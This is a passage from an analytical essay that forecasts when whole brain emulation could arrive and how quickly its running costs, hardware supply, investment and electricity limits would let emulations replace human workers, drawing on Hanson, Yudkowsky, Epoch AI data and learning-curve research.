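Scanning might come last because it is expensive. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, in his essay for Asimov Press, now thinks mapping a mouse's brain could take about five years and cost about $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human checking about 80-fold. Another is a method that makes neurons easier to tell apart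 by labeling each one with its own combination of proteins. But Schons expects a first human map to cost about $100 billion if costs scale with the size of the brain. For the price to drop to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, and checking alone now costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron.

Even djbinder's cheaper $4 billion scan would keep 16,000 microscopes busy for a year, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes annually. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. A new project to spread fruit fly mapping technology to other areas of biology has $19 million, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Because the field is so small, one rich investor could change the timetable. By djbinder's estimate, $1 billion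 would equal 10 to 50 years of current spending on emulation.

The roundworm is the best evidence that cell models will come last. Scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and a computer chip from that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, far more than the worm's 302. Forty years later, there is still no convincing digital worm. There is no convincing digital fruit fly either, even though a gaming computer can run a simple model of the fly's whole brain.

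One missing piece is how synapses change as an animal learns. Microscopes that show a synapse in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same synapse for several days in an intact brain. Recording living neurons is also difficult. The best recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, but only 2% in a mouse and almost none in a human. Schons thinks complete recordings of a mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Scientists would therefore have to infer how neurons behave from dead tissue, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

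There are reasons to discount the worm, though. A crawling worm bends too much for current software to track all its neurons, so it is in some respects harder to study than a larger animal. The field has also had little funding. And the rules by which neurons change might be largely the same in everyone, in which case scientists would need to work them out only once.

Progress on cell models could also come from a large experimental program rather than a sudden insight. djbinder describes an experiment in which laboratories grow human neurons, stimulate them, and then preserve and examine them to see what changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. A program of that size would give outsiders some warning, even if they could not tell how close it was to success.

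Cell models look like the hardest problem in 2026, but scanning a human brain may still be the last step. A team that overlooked an important molecule could not rescan the same brain, so djbinder expects developers to work out the rules for neurons first, test them on complete mouse brains, and only then scan a person. The human scan would take about a year and at least 1,000 workers, unless the developers paid for many more microscopes. It would be hard to hide. This makes Hanson's anticipated but narrow transition the most likely of the three, provided the intermediate model is detailed enough. A team that already had a suitable human scan in storage could skip this step and surprise everyone.

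The first human model might also not be a copy of any particular person. Schons expects developers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic brain without one person's memories. It would not be an emulation in the sense used here, and it would have no profession. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested starting with such a model and raising it from infancy. Even at five times human speed, 20 years of upbringing and education would take four years, so developers who wanted an experienced lawyer right away would still have to scan one.

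Scanning and cell models could both take long enough for a large hardware overhang to build up. Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. The table shows how the cost of 1,800 hours of an emulation's work, roughly one human working year, would depend on the year emulation first succeeds. The calculation starts from today's chip rental prices and assumes the emulation works around the clock.

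| First emulation works in | Intermediate model, prices halve every 2 years | Intermediate model, prices halve every 4 years | Electrical model, prices halve every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | $2.3 million | $13 million | $17 billion |
| 2048 | $35,000 | $1.6 million | $260 million |
| 2058 | $1,100 | $280,000 | $8.2 million |
| 2068 | $34 | $50,000 | $260,000 |

With the intermediate model and fast progress in chips, an emulation that arrived in 2048 would cost less than the median worker from its first day. Ten years later, it would cost less than almost anyone who works full time in a rich country. The $34 figure for 2068 is not a realistic forecast, because electricity use would also have to fall by a factor of about two million. If prices halved only every four years, an emulation that arrived in 2048 would stay expensive for a long time. The electrical model would be too expensive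 for most work even in 2068, so computers would be the last technology to arrive.

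## How fast would running costs fall after the first emulation works?

If the first emulations are expensive, they can take over jobs only as fast as their running cost falls. That cost can fall because hardware gets cheaper or because better software lets an emulation run on less hardware. The savings multiply, so if chips halve in price and an emulation needs half as many, its hardware costs a quarter as much.

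### Two rules for forecasting hardware costs

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how airplanes became cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Economists call this pattern a learning curve, or Wright's law. Each doubling of the total number ever made cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage:

cost = c₀ × (N/N₀)^−b

Here N₀ is the number made so far, c₀ is today's cost, N is the number made by some later date, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. If each doubling of the number made cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32. A tenfold fall then takes 10.3 doublings, so the total number made must reach about 1,280 times today's total.

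The rival rule is a general form of Moore's law. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the term "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by the same percentage each year, however many units people make.

The two rules give the same forecast as long as output grows at a steady rate. If total output doubles every nine months and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about a quarter every year and takes nearly eight years to fall tenfold. A forecaster who knew only the yearly rate of decline would predict the same date.

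Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They used only the data available by a given past year to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules usually gave similar forecasts because output of nearly every product had grown at a roughly steady rate. One formula that combined them matched past costs well but forecast badly, because it is hard to separate the effects of experience and time when both grow together.

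*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found that the two rules perform similarly, in a test on 51 products. The test gave Wright's law some advantage by assuming that forecasters already knew future output, whereas nobody forecasting the cost of emulations will know how many machines factories will build. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, November 2026) still called the choice between the rules an open question.

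Whether experience or the passage of time lowers costs matters for emulations because the first profitable ones might set off a sudden rise in output. The Second World War is the best test of how such a rise affects costs, because the armies' needs drove orders much more than prices did. American factories made about two-thirds of the military equipment that both sides produced. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied more than 500 products from the war, along with 152 monthly records of the labor that went into ships, aircraft and vehicles. They attributed about half of the average fall in cost to growing experience and half to the passage of time. Production of one Ford armored car peaked in September 1943 and dropped sharply the following spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. Other products responded much less to experience,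 so a surge in orders doesn't guarantee a fast fall in cost.

The fall in cost also depends on which output counts toward the learning curve. If emulations run on ordinary AI chips, manufacturers will already have made many millions of them, and the first few thousand emulations will barely add to that total. A machine designed only for emulations would start with almost no past production. With the 20% learning curve, a company that had built 100 of these machines could expect a tenfold fall in cost by the time it had built 128,000. If each machine ran one emulation, those emulations would still be a tiny part of the world's workforce.

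### How fast is computing getting cheaper?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calculates performance per dollar by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, this figure grew by 49% a year after inflation, which means it doubled every 1.7 years (with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). The longer-term rate is similar. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's P100 from 2016, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years.

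Chip performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. If an emulation had cost $100,000 a year to run on the average chip bought in 2023, it would have cost about $81,000 on chips bought in 2024 and $43,000 on those bought in 2025. With progress this uneven, emulations might enter hardly any new professions for a year and then several at once.

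The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If the total computing power ever made grows at the same rate, the price of computing falls 26% with each doubling of that total. Suppose demand for emulations made the total double twice as often, so that it grew by a factor of 6.25 a year. The price would still halve every 1.7 years under Moore's law, but every 0.9 years under Wright's law. If experience accounted for half of the usual decline, as it did on average during the war, the price would halve about every 1.2 years.

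That acceleration would take time because factories are slow to expand, and until they do, a surge in demand makes computing more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as AI companies competed for capacity. The cost of running an emulation on 20,000 of these chips, the central estimate in djbinder's essay, would have risen from $34,000 an hour to $47,000. Several cloud companies were still raising their list prices in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The first profitable emulations could cause a similar shortage, and their owners would then wait longer to use them in lower-paid professions.

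Epoch's figure also measures chips' peak calculating speed, while an emulation might depend more on memory. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by an average of 36% a year over 37 years. At that rate, the price halves about every year and a half, much like the trend for computing. But in early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of DRAM to be four to five times as high as a year before. A rise that large would cancel more than three years of progress at the historical rate.

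Farmer and Lafond allow for such shocks by treating each year's price change as a steady trend plus a random disturbance. The disturbances add up, so errors grow the further ahead one forecasts. Errors also tend to be larger for technologies that improve quickly. For example, transistor prices would fall twentyfold in six years at their average rate of decline, but by Farmer and Lafond's formulas, the final price could easily be twice or half the forecast, an error equal to almost a year and a half of progress.

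### Costs that don't fall

A forecast for chips can also mislead if other parts of the running cost fall more slowly, as has happened with wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while installation and the other costs of building a wind farm have shown no lasting decline. They think bigger turbines may be harder to install, which would cancel the savings from experience. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. By contrast, solar panels and their installation have both become 12% cheaper each year. The forecast for solar power is about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050.

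Electricity and upkeep could slow the fall in running costs if they don't get cheaper along with everything else. Suppose an emulation initially costs $1 million a year to run, and $30,000 of that never falls. If the rest halves every two years, the total takes 11.2 years to reach $50,000, compared with 8.6 years if the whole cost fell at that rate.

As chips become more energy-efficient, the electricity bill for the same work falls. In Sandberg's simulated futures, however, the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information increasingly limits these gains after 2050. To go further, engineers would have to build computers that avoid erasing information. Better software saves on chips as well as electricity, because the emulation needs fewer calculations.

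### Could better software cut the cost a thousandfold?

Hanson expected software to bring large savings soon after the first emulation worked, as he explained in a November 2008 blog post that appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A project would start with as much detail as it could afford, since its first aim would be an emulation that worked at all. Once the emulation was clearly sane and cooperative, the team would try many ways to simplify the program, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson thought that savings of "several orders of magnitude" (perhaps a factor of a thousand) would come easily. After that, savings would be hard to find. A few insights might help a lot, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements.

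Yudkowsky objected in the comments that suggesting someone could emulate a whole bird is a much weaker claim than saying they could make the emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it works. He thought the understanding needed to do that would be enough to write an artificial intelligence from scratch. He also argued that anyone who could make an emulated person a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them insane could make them smarter. If Yudkowsky was right, the period Hanson described, in which ordinary human minds get steadily cheaper, would be short.

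Hanson replied that he was measuring savings relative to the first emulation, which would probably be far more detailed than it needed to be. Removing unnecessary detail requires much less understanding than redesigning a mind.

His reply is convincing for some savings, such as those from doing the same calculation more efficiently. For example, updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it cuts the number of operations by a factor of 14 to 47 in djbinder's estimates. A programmer can make that change without knowing what any part of the brain does, though it doesn't reduce the memory an emulation needs.

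Leaving out biological detail could save more. In the 2008 roadmap, a model with simple firing neurons needs 10,000 times fewer operations than one that tracks the electrical state of each cell. Developers could remove detail by trial and error, but they might not notice everything the emulation lost. The simulated fly navigated well even though it failed more than half of its makers' checks against the living animal. Similarly, an emulated lawyer could pass an interview but lack the judgment she was copied for.

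Yudkowsky's objection applies best to a third way of saving, replacing part of the brain with an ordinary program that does the same job. Developers would have to work out what that part does for the rest of the brain. If efficient programming and simpler cell models together cut costs by less than a factor of a thousand, developers would need this understanding to reach Hanson's figure.

The remaining savings also depend on which technology arrived last. If the developers had to wait for computers to become cheap enough, they would already have used every shortcut they trusted to get the first emulation running sooner, and would probably find fewer easy savings afterward. If computers had been cheap for years, the first emulation could include plenty of unnecessary detail, but it might already cost less than most workers earn. Hanson's thousandfold saving is therefore least likely if computers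 arrive last, which is also the case where it would matter most for replacing workers.

Testing would also take time. Yudkowsky worried about emulations that seem fine at first and slowly go insane, which an afternoon's test would miss. Suppose each promising shortcut needs a six-month trial at human speed. Developers could test 100 shortcuts at once on separate copies, which would cost $50 million if each copy cost $1 million a year to run. But shortcuts that are harmless separately could do damage together, so developers would also have to test combinations. Ten successive rounds of trials would take five years, though a team with spare hardware could shorten them by running its test copies faster.

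The trials might also be illegal. Yudkowsky said they would involve torture and murder, because some copies would suffer and developers would discard them. Hanson saw nothing obviously wrong with testing shortcuts on an emulation that volunteered. If lawmakers agreed with Yudkowsky, developers would have to rely on animal emulations, which could reveal damage to movement or memory but not to a lawyer's judgment.

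### Evidence from language models

There are no data yet on how fast the cost of running emulations falls, so the nearest evidence comes from language models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run various models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of words or pieces of words each model processed by the lowest market price. Among the best-value models, the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

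Some of that price drop came from cheaper chips and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To isolate the effect of better software, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that prices still fell by a factor of about three a year. Combined with Epoch's 49% yearly improvement in hardware, that would cut the cost of running an emulation by a factor of about 4.5 each year, halving it every five and a half months.

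The pace varied with the level of ability. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold in a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Hanson's expectation that the easy savings come first, since developers had been working on the lower level of ability for longer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that newer techniques may also have helped the stronger models more. One of these is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

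Distillation illustrates why emulations might improve more slowly. An AI company can replace its model with a completely different one, and customers will be satisfied if it does equally well. An emulation has to remain the same person, and a small model trained to imitate an emulated accountant would be only a simulation of her. A language model can also be tested quickly, whereas a subtle change in an emulation's personality might take months to show.

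The prices also leave out what companies spend on developing each new model. Developers of language models can recover that expense from a huge market, while developers of the first emulations would have only a few customers, at least until the cost of emulations fell. Buyers of AI have also used the savings to run more capable models. The cost of running the best available models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned more before answering. Owners of emulations might similarly use some of their savings to restore biological detail that turned out to matter.

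A threefold saving every year is therefore probably optimistic for emulation software over a long period, though it might be too low for the first year or two if the first emulation contained a lot of unnecessary detail.

### From the best-paid workers to the median

Suppose the first profitable emulation costs $1 million a year and replaces one of the few people who earn that much. To break even with the median worker, an emulation would have to cost $50,000 a year, a twentyfold fall, or 4.3 halvings. The table shows how many years it takes for the cost to reach various wages. In the last column, software savings come quickly until the cost has fallen tenfold, after which only hardware improves.

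| Running cost falls to | Halves every 2 years | Halves every 6 months | Halves every 6 months down to $100,000, then every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 2.6 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |
| $200,000 | 4.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| $100,000 | 6.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| $50,000 | 8.6 years | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |

If only hardware improved, at Epoch's current rate, running costs would take about 7.5 years to fall from the level of first profit to that of median break-even. Uncertainty in that rate gives a range of six to ten years. The fall could take as little as two years without any help from emulated researchers, but only if emulation software also improved threefold each year, as fast as language models have.

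Software progress could make the changeover fast or barely affect it, depending on how expensive the first working emulation is. Suppose easy software improvements would cut running costs a thousandfold, as Hanson thought. If the first emulation cost $1 billion a year, these savings would bring the cost down to $1 million and run out just as emulations became profitable. The fall to $50,000 would then depend on hardware and take 8.6 years if prices halved every two years. If the first emulation cost only $10 million a year, the same savings could bring the cost down to $10,000. If the cost halved every six months, it would fall from $1 million to $50,000 in 2.2 years.

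The effect on workers would also be uneven. If running costs halved every two years, they would take as long to fall from $1 million to $500,000 as from $100,000 to $50,000, but far more people earn salaries in the lower range. Emulations would spend the first 4.6 years competing with a small minority of highly paid workers, then become cheaper than a large share of the workforce in the last two years before median break-even. People who judged the threat by the number of jobs affected so far could easily think it was much further away than it was.

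The same point would come later in poorer countries. Where the median worker earns $5,000 a year, the cost would have to fall another tenfold. That would take 6.6 more years if it halved every two years, or 1.7 years if it halved every six months.

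## How quickly could investors supply enough hardware?

Even an emulation that costs less than a worker earns can't replace anyone until someone buys a machine to run it. In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described how investors might fund these machines.

### The race to build the first emulation

Hanson thought that exclusive rights to make emulations for less than most people earn would be worth many trillions of dollars. A project with a 1% chance of success might therefore benefit society even if it cost $1 trillion. But he doubted that anyone would fund it, because investors would keep only a small part of the gain, and because so many clever people make wild claims that nobody who controls a trillion dollars would believe the scientists asking for it. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than $1 billion.

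An investor who pays $1 billion for a 1% chance of success breaks even on average if success is worth $100 billion. That is a small share of the many trillions at stake, so the investment could make sense even if imitators took most of the profit, which Hanson considered likely. If 36 groups each had an independent 1% chance, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one succeeded. But they would all depend on the same neuroscience, so many would fail for the same reason. Hanson expected most projects to close within a decade, since few investors tolerate losses for that long. Later teams would learn from the failed projects' mistakes.

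Investors now make much larger bets on computing than they did in 2008. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). However, OpenAI already has around a billion users, while an emulation company might have nothing to sell for years. A billion dollars might not fund a serious attempt, since even the lower estimate for scanning a human brain is $4 billion. A team would probably have to raise money in stages, starting with cell models.

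Hanson expected enormous investment as soon as news of the first emulation got out, even if it was very expensive to run. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the successful method without starting again. He therefore found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead, though he had no data to support this judgment. Shulman pointed out in the comments that companies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and armies for much longer.

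### Seven hundred million machines

About 3.5 billion people work. A machine that runs one emulation at human speed, day and night, works almost five times as many hours as a full-time employee. About 700 million machines could therefore match the human workforce, which makes that number a rough target for dominance. If emulations displaced people instead of adding to the work done, and earned the same hourly pay, half as many machines would be enough. If their pay fell well below human pay, more than 700 million would be needed. Halving or doubling the target changes the number of times the stock of machines must double by only one.

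If 10 million machines are already running, the stock has to double 6.1 times. This takes about one year if it doubles every two months, three years if it doubles every six months, and six years if it doubles annually.

At $100,000 each, 700 million machines would cost $70 trillion. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year and saves about a quarter of that, so the machines would take more than two years of the world's saving. At $10,000 each, they would cost $7 trillion, or less than three months of saving. Both comparisons understate the burden, because much of what the world saves goes to replacing worn-out buildings and equipment.

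Half of the machines arrive in the last doubling, so the strain is greatest then. The table compares the cost of that doubling with world output over the same period. Its final column gives the total cost if a machine starts at $100,000 and prices halve every two years.

| Stock doubles every | Time to reach 700 million | Last doubling at $100,000 each | Last doubling at $10,000 each | Total bill with falling prices |
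|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 year | 175% of world output | 18% | $52 trillion |
| 6 months | 3 years | 58% | 6% | $31 trillion |
| 12 months | 6 years | 29% | 3% | $15 trillion |

At $100,000 per machine, a one-year expansion is impossible, because its last two months would cost more than the world produces in that time. A three-year expansion would take a share of output similar to that of a world war. At $10,000 per machine, any of the three expansions would be affordable. A faster expansion also costs more, because investors have to buy most of the machines before the price has fallen.

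The machine price at which an emulation costs the same as the median worker could be much higher than either figure, up to about $545,000 in the earlier calculation for a $50,000 wage. Seven hundred million machines at that price would cost about $380 trillion, more than three years of world output. Emulations could therefore become cheaper than the median worker several years before the world could afford enough of them to do most of its work.

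Emulations would help pay for their own expansion. Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, or about $17,000 each a year. At the same hourly pay, a machine running nonstop would earn about $83,000 a year before electricity costs. If owners spent all of these earnings on more machines at $100,000 each, the number of machines would double about every ten months without outside money. At $10,000 each, it would double about every month. But wages would fall as emulations spread, and owners who expected cheaper machines next year might prefer to wait.

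### What today's chips could run

The world already has a large stock of AI chips. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100 equivalents, based on how many simple operations each can do per second. One of Google's newest chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

By the end of 2025, companies had bought about 20 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of those were running, assuming installation takes about three months. In July 2026, Epoch found that more than 60 very large data centers together represented 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of about 44 million, but the figure is approximate because some of those sites were unfinished. It is consistent with the longer trend. *Global AI computing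 capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 20 million would have grown to about 40 million by the end of July.

The table shows how many emulations 44 million H100s could run at three levels of detail. It uses a speed of 67 trillion useful operations per second for each H100, from the LessWrong essay on brain emulation. The last column assumes that the stock doubles every nine months, as quarterly sales of computing power now do.

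| Operations per second for one emulation | H100s needed for each | Emulations on today's stock | Human workers matched | Years until the stock could run 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 15 | 2.9 million | 14 million | 6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 2,900 | 14,000 | 13 |
| 10²² | 150 million | 0.3 | 1 or 2 | 23 |

Memory would reduce the number of emulations further in some cases. By the 2008 roadmap's figures, the 10¹⁸ model would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s, so the whole stock could hold only 440 such emulations. The LessWrong essay's central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation would allow 2,200 emulations, enough to match about 11,000 workers. Even if somebody finished the scanning and the cell models tomorrow, emulations would take over few jobs unless a brain needs far less computing than most researchers expect.

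At 20,000 chips per emulation, a team that controlled every AI chip on Earth could run only 2,200 copies. In an early version of the race, described in reply to Hanson, Shulman suggested that the first team could buy up much of the world's existing hardware and run millions of copies of loyal experts. That would require a large hardware overhang, or an emulation that needs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The team could buy from just a few sellers, since five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government could also seize the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

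The forecasts in the table's last column assume that the boom can continue as long as necessary. Some of its growth comes from better chips, and the rest has to come from more spending. With performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, the 10¹⁵ case would require yearly spending to rise about 20-fold over six years. The 10¹⁸ case would require it to rise about 1,000-fold over 13 years, to several times today's world output. Long before then, growth would have to slow or chips would have to improve faster.

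According to Epoch AI, growth in quarterly additions has already slowed to its present rate from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. But counting operations may understate progress on work that depends heavily on memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold while its raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. Emulations also depend on memory and on connections between chips, so they might benefit from some of the same improvements.

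### How fast money can move

The data-center boom is the best available evidence of how quickly investors would respond to profitable emulations. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune reported in October, total up to $740 billion, 80% more. At $100,000 each, that would pay for more than seven million machines, close to the 10 million in the example.

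If the price then halved every two years and the number of machines doubled annually, the final doubling would cost about $5 trillion. Spending that grew 80% a year would rise from $740 billion to $5 trillion in a little over three years, well before the end of the six-year expansion. Investors could therefore fund the expansion by increasing spending at a rate they have already achieved, although nobody has sustained that rate on this scale for that long.

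A faster expansion would need new sources of money. The big technology companies have paid for most of the boom with their own profits, but according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth therefore depends on lenders and outside shareholders, who can supply large sums quickly but can also stop quickly if the returns disappoint. Profitable emulations would give them better evidence of returns than most AI projects have, because a lender could compare an emulated lawyer's fees with the price of the machine.

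OpenAI shows how fast one company can add computing power when suppliers cooperate. The electrical power of the computers it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch estimates that their computing power rose about 17-fold, doubling roughly every six months, because the chips also improved. OpenAI mainly rented the computers from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, so part of its growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Emulation companies as a group could increase their share only by outbidding other users.

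Outbidding those users for chips would be expensive. The chip shortage had not ended by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for the output of AI models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Factories, lithography machines and power lines

Investment can double in months, but adding chipmaking equipment takes years. A new advanced chip factory usually takes two to four years to build and bring into full production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. It sells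 around 50 a year, and each takes about a year to build from parts from thousands of suppliers.

Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes about three months to go through hundreds of processing steps, so manufacturers could not double the stock of machines every two months by spending sales income on new chips. To grow that fast, they would have to start production before anyone knew how well emulations were selling.

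Manufacturers can temporarily expand production faster by shifting existing capacity to their most profitable product. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to two million H100 equivalents, according to researcher Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

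Manufacturers can repeat this only so many times. AI chips already bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). If TSMC stopped making chips for phones, laptops and cars, its AI chip output might triple, or rise somewhat more because AI chips sell at higher prices. Older production lines could not make AI chips at all. Tripling production would triple the yearly supply of new machines, but the example requires 70 times as many machines as there were at the start.

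The Second World War shows how fast production can grow when a government converts a whole industry. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production every year on average. Carmakers stopped producing civilian cars in early 1942 and used their plants and workers to make tanks, engines and bombers. The expansion could draw on people left unemployed by the Depression and on a large engineering industry whose workers already knew how to cut and press metal. Car plants could also be converted to build racks, cooling pipes or transformers for data centers, but their machinery can't make chips, and there is no closely related industry that could be converted to make them.

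Annual doubling is therefore a reasonable benchmark for an emergency effort that starts from existing factories. It would increase the stock from 10 million machines to 700 million in about six years. A faster expansion would need factories already built for another purpose, and AI companies are now paying for many of these. If emulations arrive during this construction, their owners could bid for the factories' output.

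Data centers go up much faster than chip factories. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus 1 site in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and had 200,000 by February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. The company put Colossus in an empty factory and brought in gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. In the busiest data-center regions of the United States, a large new site can wait several years for a grid connection.

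Electricity would become a much harder limit if emulations spread to most jobs. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, that many chips require over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, the 20,000 chips for one emulation would draw at least 13 megawatts. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, so if 700 million machines used all of it, each could draw only 5 kilowatts. Emulations would have to become more than 2,600 times as energy-efficient as on those chips, and running them would still leave no electricity for other uses.

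The supply of electricity is a much stricter limit than its price. An emulation that draws 350 kilowatts could just about compete with the median worker if its hardware were free, but 700 million of them would need 70 times the world's present electricity supply. The first million might be profitable even if there were no practical way to power the next hundred million. More efficient chips would lower the electricity bill and let the same supply run more emulations, while cheaper chips alone would only increase the demand for power.

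### How fast could factories copy themselves?

All these estimates assume today's industry, in which people build the factories and power lines. Hanson expects growth to speed up once emulations can do that work too, and he estimates in *The Age of Em* that an economy run by emulations would double in size every few weeks. He bases this partly on past jumps in the rate of economic growth and partly on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass.

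Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains the second argument. Factories can make an amount of equipment equal to what they already have in a few weeks to a few months. Companies rarely expand that fast, because they would run short of workers. Emulations would remove that limit, so equipment and labor could grow together. Economists describe this case with what they call an AK model, in which output is proportional to the amount of capital:

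growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out each year

If output per dollar of capital stays the same as the economy gets bigger, growth continues at a steady rate. For the economy to double every month, each dollar of capital would have to add new capital at a rate of more than eight dollars a year, after allowing for wear. Rich countries today produce about 30 cents of output a year for each dollar of buildings and machinery. Unlimited labor would raise that figure, since many machines now stand idle at night, but running a factory around the clock would increase its hours at most a few times over.

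In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the buildings and machines each one owns. He then calculated how fast all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work. He found that they could double in size in about a year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. He wrote about robots controlled by AI, but the calculation would be the same for robots controlled by emulations if they cost about as much.

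Running plants for longer hours would not shorten the economy's doubling time to Hanson's estimate of a few weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a more technical version of the calculation, puts the doubling time at 0.82 years if plants run hard but stop for maintenance. If every plant ran nonstop, the economy would still take half a year to double. Doubling in a few weeks would require production to be several times faster than that.

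The two estimates differ mainly in what has to be copied. A workshop can make its own weight in machine tools fairly quickly if somebody else supplies the steel, electricity, roads and buildings. An economy also has to reproduce all of those, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Mass is also a poor measure of how hard chips are to make. A chip weighs a few grams, but a factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. Binder's method accounts for such costs, so I find it the better guide to an economy that uses present production methods.

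Binder regards his figure as conservative, because industry designed those methods for human workers. A factory designed for robots could be smaller, run faster and do without corridors and canteens. Larger production runs would bring further savings. His result also hardly changes if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they would make up only a small part of the equipment in such an economy. But emulations on present-day hardware would cost far more than that, and a machine that needed 20,000 chips would account for most of the cost of almost any factory.

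Owners would also have to give up a great deal of consumption for the economy to grow at the maximum rate. Today, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. Binder's fastest case assumes that nearly all output goes into more factories and machines. If half did, the economy would double every 20 months.

Hanson's few weeks apply to an economy that emulations already run, and Binder's single year applies once automated industry is in place, so neither describes the start of the changeover. In Binder's model of the earlier period, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the following two, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions a year over a few years. At first, investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction work, and factories might hire more people.

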